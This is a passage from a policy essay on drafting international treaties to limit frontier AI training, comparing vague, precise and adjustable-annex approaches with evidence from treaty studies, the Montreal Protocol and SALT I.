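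The MIRI draft is narrower than the companion text but vaguer. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train the same model with 10 percent less computation. The companion text clearly restricts this work, but the saving probably isn't "dramatic" enough for the MIRI draft to cover it. Yet eleven successive savings of this size would cut the computation needed to less than a third, which is about what the field has historically achieved in a year. Both texts are also difficult to apply because researchers often don't know how much a method will help until they have tried it.

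A division of the technical body would classify the research and answer questions about the boundary, so the parties would not have to settle every case in advance. The division would still need a way to tell harmless from dangerous work. Scher acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI is one of the challenges of verification.

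Even the definition of artificial intelligence is very broad. Scher and colleagues concede that it may be too broad and needs refinement to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They chose it because a treaty that covered only machine learning could encourage researchers to develop methods it did not cover.

### Short lists of red lines

Governments could instead ban a few specific uses or abilities of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025 with the support of prominent scientists and former political leaders, urged governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. It leaves governments to choose what to ban, but its organisers' examples include delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI and building systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation.

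A short list is narrow, but each item can still be vague. A ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions clearly covers software that can fire missiles on its own, but it is less clear whether it covers an officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation and almost always does. How investigators would check a ban on self-replication depends on whether it prohibits the act or the ability. They might find evidence that a system had copied itself to another computer, but to decide whether a system is able to, they would have to agree on what tools it may use in a test, how many attempts it gets and how well defended the other computer should be.

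Politicians and the public can see what harm each red line is supposed to prevent. The limits in the MIRI draft are easier to measure but less directly tied to harm, since a training run can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and produce a harmless model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but note that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Delay, evasion and obsolescence

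Precise text takes longer to negotiate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the full report on its draft runs to over fifty pages, and many of the definitions would still need annexes. The START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent talks. Supporters can reply that some of this time is useful. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making as a process in which governments examine their interests and sometimes discover new ones. A government that has argued over the meaning of "training run" should be better prepared to apply the rule.

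Scher and colleagues also want a text ready before leaders decide to act. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and exact drafting can't create it. They therefore propose to build up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. Supporters of broad text recommend something similar for the near term.

A party can also use exact terms to plan conduct that falls just outside them, such as training a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP or keeping its chips in separate sets of 16. The first defence is to set the limit well below the level that seems dangerous, so that conduct just under it does little harm. The MIRI draft does this, with a cap below the computation used for some models that already existed in 2025. It also forbids parties to split up their chips to escape the definition of a cluster, and restricts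 research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds. These clauses reintroduce arguments about purpose, but only where they supplement the numerical rules. Under a vague text, a party might not need to evade the rules, because it could insist that its conduct was allowed.

Precise numbers can also be wrong from the start. Chayes and Chayes mention that the quotas set by the international whaling convention were so high that the whale population crashed even though members fully complied. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses that need further study.

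Even a well-chosen cap can go out of date. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, then after two years a training run at the cap could produce a model that would have taken nine times as much computation when the parties signed. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow this down, so the usefulness of its most exact limit depends partly on one of its vaguest clauses. If those restrictions fail, the parties will have to keep lowering the cap, and they would have to negotiate each change unless they had agreed beforehand on a quicker way to make it.

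## The case for a general treaty with detailed annexes that can be changed

Supporters of adjustable annexes would put only lasting duties in the treaty itself. Details that go out of date, such as a compute cap, would go in annexes that the parties could change more easily.

Like constructive ambiguity, this approach lets states sign before they have settled everything, but they sign knowing which questions are open. In the consultation draft from the first section, two delegations accepted the same word in different senses, and nobody was responsible for deciding which sense applied. In a treaty with annexes, the parties would state that they had yet to agree on a consultation procedure, and would name the body that must write it, the vote needed to adopt it and the deadline. Neither delegation could then tell its parliament that the treaty already adopted its interpretation.

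If the main text takes two years to negotiate and the annex is due eighteen months later, the parties should have a working rule after three and a half years, provided that ratification is complete by then. An ambiguous text sets no date by which they can expect a working rule.

### Framework conventions and a conditional treaty

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, annexes or decisions. A protocol is another treaty made under the main one, and it usually binds only the states that ratify it. An annex is part of the treaty it is attached to, and the parties can agree in advance on a quick way to change it.

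*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI agreements, including two for framework conventions. In one of them, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas warn that separate treaties on separate AI problems could fragment international law. They would prefer one broad convention in which some duties are exact and others general, depending on how much political will and technical certainty there is for each. They recognise that such a convention could be too broad, so they recommend listing the likely protocols in it, with a timetable for negotiating them, and setting up an institution for verification and implementation at the start.

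The other proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) by Cass-Beggs and others, lists nine possible protocols on sharing the benefits of AI, addressing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about how to govern it. Only an international joint laboratory could develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could go above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed. "Tolerable" and "unacceptable" are about as vague as "safe" until somebody defines them, so the proposal depends heavily on what the parties agree later.

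Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only with strict oversight. AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count the computation. They would also test each model during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its developer paused.

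Their review gives a good reason to leave the compute threshold to specialists. The thresholds in existing proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which has the lowest threshold, would have the parties meet at least once a year to review it, while the researchers Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Parliaments probably could not ratify a new threshold that often.

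The conditional treaty is less clear about who decides that a risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues don't specify what happens if one country's institute would allow a model and another's would stop it. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together performed similar functions. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe. A pause would therefore depend partly on an institute's judgement of its own country's companies, and rival governments may not trust that judgement.

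### How the ozone limits became stricter

The best precedent for adjustable limits is the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments began with a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, because they could not agree on controls. The United States and several allies wanted to ban most uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, while the European Community preferred to limit production capacity. The convention mainly committed its parties to research and left restrictions to later protocols, as Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

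Talks on a protocol opened in December 1986, after British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The United States proposed staged cuts of up to 95 percent in CFCs, while the European Community at first wanted little more than a freeze. In September 1987 they settled on a 50 percent cut by the end of the century, with a ten-year delay for developing countries with low CFC use.

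Article 2 of the Protocol lets the parties adjust the controls, so neither side had to treat 50 percent as final. Expert panels first assess the science, the technology and the costs. A party then proposes a change, which the secretariat must circulate at least six months before the parties meet. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, this majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A later amendment instead requires the majority to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and a party that cannot accept it can only withdraw.

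Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

In June 1990 the parties used both procedures at the same meeting. They adjusted the 50 percent cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out by 2000, and this took effect about eight months later, in March 1991. They also adopted an amendment that added other chemicals. It entered into force in August 1992, just over two years after the meeting, and only for the states that had ratified it. In 1992 the parties adjusted the CFC deadline again, to 1996 for industrialised countries.

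The parties have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica. Nearly every state has joined, and Finke reports that none has withdrawn.

The adjustment procedure was only one reason for this. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they found substitutes. The parties also restricted trade with states that stayed out, and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. Finke also points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. With ozone, governments had time to spend two years with a convention that restricted nothing. For AI, Finke would put restrictions in place from the start and let the parties decide later on the conditions for relaxing them.

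### Who could change a limit on AI training

A procedure for changing an annex must specify who may propose a change, who assesses it, who approves it and when it takes effect. Under the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, the head of the treaty organisation has 60 days to evaluate a proposed technical or administrative change, and the executive council has 90 days to examine it, according to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The chemical weapons ban also has an easier procedure for technical changes, such as changes to its lists of chemicals, than for amendments.

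The draft AI treaties differ most on who approves a change:

| Draft | Who could change the training limit | Vote and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, urgent changes | The Director-General of the technical body | Acts alone and at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it |
| Scher and colleagues, other changes | The technical body | Any Executive Council member can veto |
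| Companion text to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The technical secretariat, if the limit counts as an "implementation method" | Majority of the Executive Council |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | The parties | Review at least once a year |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | No voting rule or deadline |

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General may use the urgent procedure only if inaction poses a security risk. The procedure covers the cap on training, the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. If somebody discovered a much more efficient training method, for example, the Director-General could lower the training cap that day. Thirty days later, the United States and China, the first members of the council, would both have to agree to keep the lower cap.

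The technical body has other powers almost as important as setting the cap. It keeps the list of methods that developers may use in larger training runs, and can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. It can also test whether the models that developers are still allowed to train have become more dangerous for a given amount of computation. Under a fixed treaty, the parties might discover such a change but be unable to act on it for years.

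The drafters still have to define which changes count as technical. *Article XIV* of the companion text lets the secretariat change "specific definitions and implementation methods" with a majority of the council, but requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions". It isn't clear which of these covers raising the training cap tenfold. Under *Article IV*, exempting a particular activity from the cap takes two-thirds of the council. If the cap is an implementation method, a bare majority that couldn't exempt a single activity might be able to raise the cap for everyone.

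The two texts also have very different rules for amendments. In the companion text, one-third of the parties must support an amendment before the others consider it, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, however, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Counting silence as consent should help with governments that are slow or uninterested, but not with one that objects. Scher and colleagues allow the council alone to amend the agreement by consensus. The United States and China could therefore rewrite every other party's duties, while the others could only make recommendations. This would be quick but might deter states that would otherwise join.

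### Relaxing or ending the limits

Governments may be more willing to accept a cap if they know when they can raise or end it. Finke calls the test for raising a cap a "relaxation condition" and looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these agreements set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their rules on ending dealt with states that wanted to leave earlier.

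A relaxation condition should be accurate, so that the parties meet it only when AI development has become safe enough, and verifiable, so that they can agree on whether they have met it. Finke argues that these two aims generally conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with safety, and developers could spend the last months before it preparing to race. Progress in safety research and society's readiness for AI would be a more accurate condition, but harder to verify. The parties could let a council of experts judge this progress, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being bound by its decision.

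Finke describes an experiment that shows how a verifiable condition can mislead. Researchers invited people to try to make a protected AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. After 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had succeeded in all ten. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had. If a treaty had allowed the cap to rise after 3,000 hours without a complete success, the parties could have raised it on the basis of a system that could not withstand another week of testing.

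Finke considers accuracy the more important aim for governments that fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but does not choose a condition for relaxing the limits. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for the parties to accept. If they still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This deadline favours any government that wants to resume development, because it could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Keeping the limits in place until the parties agreed to relax them would remove this incentive, but governments might hesitate to sign an agreement that a single rival could prolong indefinitely.

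Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, as would Scher and colleagues, but they disagree about how much notice a state should give. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let a party leave in time to stay ahead. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause.

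Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. They worry more about the departing state racing ahead. Finke's four-month notice period offers little protection against that, because a party could build a data centre during those months and start training on the day it left.

### Power, deadlock and missing annexes

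Governments may refuse to let a technical body or a majority of other states change their duties. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) examined 491 amendment procedures from a set of 691 environmental agreements and found that most gave every party a veto. Agreements between states of very unequal power were less likely to have an amendment procedure, and when they had one, it tended to protect each state's control more. Bélanger and Morin infer that dominant states are reluctant to join treaties that others can amend without their consent. The United States and China would probably be at least as reluctant to join such a treaty on frontier AI.

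Many treaties reassure such states by letting each party opt out of a change, but this divides the parties into groups with different duties. At the time of the study, the parties to the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants had added 20 substances to its original list of 12. Australia had accepted none of these, India eight and China eleven. The convention can still do some good despite these gaps, but a training cap probably could not, because the other leading states would have little reason to comply with a lower cap once one of them had refused it.

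States sometimes accept frequent changes to a treaty. Bélanger and Morin report that governments have amended the 1974 convention on safety at sea 58 times, and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times. Most technical changes to that convention take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. However, rules about lifeboats do not affect the balance of power, so this example shows only that states will delegate technical details when the stakes are modest.

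Supporters of adjustable annexes can reply that negotiators could lower the stakes by limiting the technical body's powers. For example, the body could set the cap anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, while a cap outside this range would require an amendment. Each government could then work out the most it stood to lose before it signed. Negotiators could also copy the Protocol's original voting rule and require the majority to represent half of the parties' AI computing capacity. A country that owned more than half would then have a veto.

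Vetoes make it easier to attract powerful states, but they also make deadlock more likely. Naidu (2026), in *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making*, describes two provisions of the World Trade Organization's founding agreement as "doubly locked" because they require consensus to operate and every member must accept any change to them. A consensus rule can be almost impossible to remove, so negotiators who want majority voting should include it in the original treaty text.

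Changes are much harder to pass when many members hold vetoes. If each member of a council has a 90 percent chance of supporting a change, and they decide independently, two members will both agree 81 percent of the time, while fifteen will all agree only 21 percent of the time. This favours the small council that Scher and colleagues propose, though the United States and China might well take opposite sides on purpose.

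Deadlock usually leaves the old rule in place, so a compute cap would grow looser as methods improved. Drafters could instead make the cap fall automatically unless the council votes to keep it. If the cap began at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell to a third of its level each year, it would be about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, the best model anyone could train under the cap would stay roughly as capable as before, so a deadlock would preserve the original bargain. This could not continue for long, because the cap would eventually reach the level of ordinary consumer computers, which governments would find much harder to monitor.

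The parties may also never agree on an annex. The Paris Agreement's rulebook took years to finish, and governments decided not to open the 2025 pandemic agreement for signature until they had agreed on an annex on sharing pathogens. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves the precise definition of AI chips and the details of monitoring to annexes. Inspectors could do some of their work without these annexes, but a government could keep particular chips from being counted for as long as it blocked the definition.

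Supporters' best reply is that states should sign a first version of the essential annexes together with the treaty. The Montreal Protocol already had its list of chemicals and its first schedule of cuts when governments signed it. An AI agreement could start with a provisional cap and a provisional definition of AI chips, which would apply until the parties replaced them. A government could still block the replacement, but it would gain less by doing so. Negotiators would have to agree on some exact numbers before signature, which brings back part of the delay that broad text is meant to avoid. But a number that everyone expects to revise within a year or two should be easier to accept than one that may last for decades.

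## What statistical studies show about wording, speed and compliance

Researchers can in principle test some claims about broad, precise and adjustable texts by comparing many agreements. If loose wording saves time, loosely worded agreements should be signed sooner than precise ones on equally difficult subjects. If it weakens compliance, governments should carry out less of what they agreed to in loose terms than in precise ones. There are too few AI agreements for such a comparison, so the evidence comes from agreements on trade, the environment, human rights and war. Much of it measures something other than wording, such as how much a treaty required or whether governments ratified it.

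### How researchers measure precision

The simplest method is to have people read each agreement and grade it. Koremenos and Hong, in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, report such grades for a random sample of 234 international agreements:

| Subject | Very or somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Environment | 30% | 49% | 21% |
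| Human rights | 39% | 46% | 15% |
| Security | 19% | 45% | 36% |

Koremenos and Hong find that human rights agreements are not unusually vague once the analysis accounts for the number of parties and the kind of disagreement between governments. The two scholars don't attribute the vagueness to governments failing to take these agreements seriously. In many subjects governments disagree about which version of a rule to adopt, but only in some do they all have to adopt the same one. If a treaty tells two rivals only to "reduce ballistic weapons", and one makes deep cuts while the other makes small ones, the first may end up worse off than with no treaty. But if two states agree to abolish child labour, and one counts everybody under 18 as a child while the other stops at 15, both still prefer the agreement to nothing.

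Grades are hard to reproduce. One group of political scientists has described the European Union as highly precise, and another has described it as deliberately imprecise. Other researchers have therefore built a dictionary-based index of imprecision, which a computer can calculate for any treaty. They searched nearly 500 scholarly works for words that signal vagueness and found seven, including "appropriate", "reasonable" and "necessary". They then added synonyms, which brought the list to 54. The index is the share of a treaty's sentences that contain at least one listed word. It averaged 9.3 percent across the founding treaties of 76 international organisations.

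The index is easy to check, but it misses a lot. It would flag the safety draft from the first section because of the word "appropriate", but it isn't designed to detect that delegations understand "consultation" in two different ways. It also leaves out annexes and protocols, so a general treaty with an exact annex would look vaguer than it is.

Koremenos found that vague agreements are more likely than precise ones to give an international body the authority to settle disputes, presumably because such a body can narrow the range of acceptable readings. Similarly, in the index, organisations with more delegated authority tend to have vaguer founding treaties. Founding treaties were also vaguer when a major power was among the founders, and the result was similar when the researchers used the number of major powers instead. If a vague treaty works well, the reason may therefore be its dispute-settlement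 body rather than its wording.

### The selection problem

Negotiators use vague wording mostly where they disagree, and governments might have found those clauses hard to keep however they were worded.

Suppose there are 200 clauses, half on easy subjects and half on hard ones. Governments keep 90 percent of the easy clauses and 50 percent of the hard ones, whatever the wording. Negotiators write 80 of the easy clauses precisely, but only 20 of the hard ones. Governments then keep 82 percent of the precise clauses and 58 percent of the vague ones, a gap of 24 points, although the wording made no difference.

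The same problem can make vague wording appear to slow negotiations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Cold War opponents agreed on principles for security in Europe, is the vaguest of the 76 founding treaties on the dictionary-based index, with a listed word in 23.4 percent of its sentences. It took two and a half years and thousands of sessions to negotiate. The Bangkok Declaration, which founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, has no listed words, and its drafters needed only a few meetings. The Helsinki talks were long because the parties disagreed about so much, which is probably also why they used so many vague words.

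Statisticians can correct for the difficulty of a subject if they can measure it. But the strength of a disagreement between delegations is hard to observe, especially if the delegations have used an ambiguous word to hide it.

### How long negotiations take

Studies of negotiating time have mostly left out wording. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, tested whether the length of talks on 168 multilateral agreements depended on the involvement of international and nongovernmental organisations, the number of parties and the duration of the agreement. She found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security agreements took longer, while talks on other subjects were shorter. Gilligan and Simonelli, in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, describe a data set on 170 such agreements that adds variables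 for the length of the talks, the first proposer and the number of states. These variables cannot show whether a vaguer text would have been quicker to negotiate.

Rose and Moser, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009 and found that negotiations also took longer when more countries took part.

A comparison of 198 trade agreements concluded after 1990 comes closer to measuring scope. The time from the opening of talks to signature ranged from 26 days (India and Sri Lanka) to nearly 14 years (Australia and South Korea), with a median of about 645 days. The researchers coded each agreement on 152 yes-or-no features and compared these with what each party had accepted in earlier agreements. Talks took longer when the parties' earlier agreements differed more. They also took longer when the new agreement went further than the parties'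 earlier ones, but only among democracies. Democracies took about 279 days longer to sign an agreement that went beyond their earlier ones on a further 10 percent of the features.

The researchers think democratic leaders hesitate because voters may punish them for unfamiliar commitments. When the researchers ignored the parties' earlier commitments, they found that how much an agreement covered had no significant effect on speed.

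Agreements that let a party escape its obligations in some circumstances, such as by imposing anti-dumping duties, took less time to negotiate. Those with strict conditions on using these escapes took longer. This gives some support to the case for flexible text, but an escape clause can be precisely worded. The 152 features cover what governments promised and don't measure how clearly the promises were worded.

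According to bargaining theory, a government has more reason to hold out for better terms, and so prolong the talks, if it expects the terms to last and other parties to enforce them. Suppose a government values its preferred version of a clause at 2 units a year more than its rival's version, loses 1 unit for each month of delay, and is sure to win if it waits long enough. If the agreement lasts three years, the better version is worth 6 more units, so the government should hold out for up to six months. If the agreement lasts thirty years, the limit rises to sixty months. But if there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will enforce the clause, the sixty months fall to twelve.

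*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tests the part of this theory about duration, using a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. The selection problem may explain some of this difference, since governments might choose end dates for agreements that matter less to them and would have been quick to negotiate anyway.

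Loose wording may shorten talks because governments don't expect it to bind them. If so, that same expectation also weakens compliance, and negotiators can't easily get faster talks without weaker compliance. This undermines the case for constructive ambiguity unless each side expects its own reading to prevail.

All of these studies cover only agreements that governments eventually concluded, so they leave out talks that collapsed over wording, which is where ambiguity should help most. They also measure the time to signature rather than the time to a working rule.

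### Ratification of five environmental agreements

Kassab and Zaki (2025), in *Agree to disagree?*, measure how precision relates to ratification, not negotiating time. They examined five agreements between 1995 and 2018 and found that vagueness generally made countries less likely to ratify. Countries that did ratify vague agreements tended to have higher carbon dioxide emissions.

The first result is surprising because a vague agreement should be easier to join. Kassab and Zaki explain that governments join partly to hold others to a high standard, and a vague text gives them little assurance that others will meet one. In their model, precision attracts members when most of the negotiating states have moderate or high institutional capacity (the ability to turn a policy into results). It deters them when many states have little capacity or when capacity varies widely.

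In an earlier working paper, *Agree to Disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2020) explain that they gave each agreement 0, 1 or 2 points for each of six features: how exactly it specified the controlled substances, its numerical targets, its means of implementation, its reporting rules, its sanctions and its incentives for developing countries. The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols scored 10 out of 12, the Paris Agreement scored 5, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the UN climate convention scored 4 each.

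Several of these features have little to do with wording. An agreement gets two points for sanctions if it has financial penalties or imposes stricter targets on violators, and two points for incentives if it offers developing countries money. Some countries may therefore have ratified a "precise" agreement because of the money it offered.

A worse problem is that the working paper predicts ratification using a measure of vagueness that is partly calculated from ratification. To get a figure for each country, Kassab and Zaki multiplied each agreement's vagueness score by 1 if the country had ratified it and by 0 if it had not. Their model of whether a country ratified any of the five agreements accounts for 98.6 percent of the variation when it includes this measure. Political decisions are rarely that predictable, and a similar model that uses the number of earlier ratifiers instead of vagueness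 accounts for 63.3 percent.

The result on emissions is weak too. In the working paper's fullest model, one more unit of vagueness was associated with about 3 percent more carbon dioxide emissions. The association was not statistically significant in a model that covered more countries but left out institutional differences. Carbon dioxide emissions are also a poor measure of compliance with the two ozone treaties.

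Kassab and Zaki also describe larger studies that found the opposite. Bernauer and colleagues (2013) compared 211 global environmental treaties and found that precise obligations reduced the number of countries that ratified, while clear provisions on monitoring and enforcement did not. Spilker and Koubi (2016) studied the decisions of 160 countries on 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries were less likely to ratify "hard" agreements. They classed an agreement as hard if it had at least two of three features: quantitative targets, a monitoring or enforcement mechanism, and a procedure for settling disputes.

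These samples are more convincing than five agreements, but the measures again mix precision with how much an agreement demands. A numerical target is more precise than a promise to make an effort, and it usually requires more of states. The evidence gives some reason to think that precise, demanding obligations deter states, but it doesn't show whether states would have objected to the same demands in vaguer words.

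### A near experiment with human rights institutions

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) avoids much of the selection problem by studying the Paris Principles of 1991. This non-binding agreement covers how to design national human rights institutions, which are public bodies that promote and protect human rights within a country. In most negotiations, states water down the terms they dislike, but they had almost no opportunity to do so with the Paris Principles. The text still contains both firm and flexible terms.

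The Paris Principles are much closer to an experiment than an ordinary treaty is, because the flexible terms were not simply the ones that governments had resisted. In a true experiment, researchers would choose at random which tasks to describe firmly and which flexibly, so any later difference in what governments did would be due to the wording or to chance. The wording of the Paris Principles was not chosen at random, and the drafters may have used firmer terms for the tasks they thought most important, so some bias could remain.

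Linos and Pegram examined 22 institutional safeguards in 107 countries and added case studies. Negotiators who compromise on flexible wording hope that states will at least partly comply with it. Governments may instead respond strategically by shifting effort from flexibly worded tasks to firmly worded ones.

Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, even though the agreement was non-binding. Authoritarian states either ignored the flexible tasks or reduced their efforts on them. Including a task in flexible terms seems to have achieved no more in those states than leaving it out. Linos and Pegram conclude that compromise on wording has much greater drawbacks than scholars had believed.

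This is better evidence that wording itself changes conduct than any comparison of whole treaties. However, it concerns the design of an institution, not how well the institution then protected people. A government can give a human rights commission all the recommended powers and then largely ignore its findings. Firm wording might also have less effect on a task that required the government to give up something it valued highly.

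### Whether interests matter more than wording

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments often comply because they have promised little more than they would have done anyway, and they think this explains most of the compliance record. Chayes and Chayes, by contrast, blame many breaches on ambiguity and limited capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom focus on the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper cooperation gives governments more to gain by cheating, even when the wording is clear, so it needs stronger enforcement.

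Suppose two governments agree not to allow training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP, when none of their companies plans to exceed 10²⁷. The rule is exact and compliance will be perfect, but the agreement has changed nothing. If they lower the cap to 10²⁵, the rule is just as exact, but both now have a reason to cheat. A study that compared precise and vague treaties without measuring depth, meaning how much each treaty required states to change their behavior, could easily attribute to precision compliance that was never in doubt.

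The Paris Principles are harder to explain in this way, because the same governments treated the document's firm tasks differently from its flexible ones. The flexible tasks may have been more burdensome, but it seems more likely that both interests and wording matter, and that their importance depends on the stakes.

The model of cheating used earlier in the case for precise text shows how this could work. Precision raises r, the chance that others recognise a breach once they discover it, while depth raises B, the gain from cheating. With the other figures unchanged, both the vague and the exact rule deter a breach if B is below 7.5, and neither does if B is above about 24.5, so the wording changes the outcome only when B is between these values.

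Morrow (2007), a study of compliance with agreements on prisoners of war, also found that clear law makes a difference only in some circumstances. Part of the study concerned reciprocity, the extent to which each side's conduct matches the other's. According to the passage Koremenos and Hong quote, legal clarity significantly affected reciprocity when at least one side had not ratified the relevant treaty, but had no statistically discernible effect when both had.

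Each side may already have known from ratification what to expect from the other, so that clearer rules added little. Prisoners of war are also an unusual case because each side often holds some of the other's soldiers and can retaliate in kind without first winning a legal argument. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't prove that there is none. Still, Morrow's result is a reason not to assume that clearer text always improves compliance between states that have both accepted a treaty.

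### Applying the evidence to two rivals

The finding that talks take longer with more countries probably applies to negotiations over a limit on AI training, and it favours starting with two countries, such as the United States and China. The finding on end dates gives some support to a short agreement like Finke's five-year proposal, although an expiry date has drawbacks.

The estimate of 279 days does not apply to an agreement between these two governments to limit AI training. It is an estimate for democracies, so it would not cover this pair, and it depends on comparing a new agreement with the parties' earlier ones. The two governments have no earlier treaty limiting AI training. A limit would be almost entirely new to both, which suggests slow talks, but the trade data can't show how slow.

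Kassab and Zaki's model gives little reason to think that precision would deter either government, since both have considerable capacity to carry out what they promise. If they refused an exact limit, it would more likely be because the limit was too demanding. The model also assumes that each country considers how many others join, which matters much less with two parties. Each would mainly want to know whether the other was keeping to the limit.

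Koremenos and Hong's distinction applies fairly directly to AI agreements. A training limit resembles their example of ballistic weapons, because a government that read it strictly while its rival read it loosely could be worse off than with no agreement. Incident reporting is more like their example of child labour, because differing definitions would do little harm. Vague treaties also tend to come with a court or other body to settle disputes, and rivals may be unwilling to accept one.

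The evidence on the Paris Principles suggests that combining firm and flexible duties is risky. If a treaty set an exact cap on training but required only "appropriate" tests before deployment, a government might obey the cap, neglect the tests, and cite its compliance with the cap as evidence of good faith. The warning seems reasonable for drafters, particularly where one party is authoritarian. But an average over 107 countries cannot predict what one government will do, and safeguards for a human rights commission don't affect the balance of power, as limits on AI might. AI companies' voluntary commitments are closer in subject, but companies face different pressures than states do.

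Wording alone could not deter a government that expected secret training to give it a decisive lead. The nuclear weapons treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union involved similarly high stakes, but there are so few that researchers have to examine them one at a time.

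## Arms control: how disputed terms played out

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties contain most of the kinds of wording discussed so far, from an undefined adjective to an exact number of kilotons. The parties to these treaties also had reasons to expect cheating, as rivals in frontier AI would. Five cases show what negotiators left open and how long the resulting disputes lasted.

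### SALT I and the "heavy" missile

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) on 17 November 1969, according to NTI, an American nuclear security group. Two and a half years later, on 26 May 1972, they signed two agreements, including the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles.

American negotiators worried most about the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, and wanted to stop the Soviet Union from putting missiles of that size into launchers built for smaller ones. Article II therefore banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones, but it defined neither word. The Americans had proposed a volume limit close to the 70 cubic metres of the existing SS-11, but the Soviet side refused. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979),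 Sidney Graybeal, a member of the American team, said he believed the Soviets refused because they already knew how big their next missile would be.

A few days before the signing, Smith (1972), the head of the American delegation, told the White House in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that he would announce a definition unilaterally. The United States would count a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed.

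The two sides did define a similar term on 26 May, the day of the signing. They had agreed not to make missile silos "significantly" larger, and Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces their understanding that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent. This limit kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, but Graybeal told the senators that nobody should have expected it to keep out a missile of intermediate size.

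The Soviet Union began testing such a missile, the SS-19, in April 1973. American analysts took some time to estimate its volume, and officials then debated how to raise the matter before doing so in early 1975. The State Department concluded that the SS-19 contradicted the American statement but did not violate the agreement.

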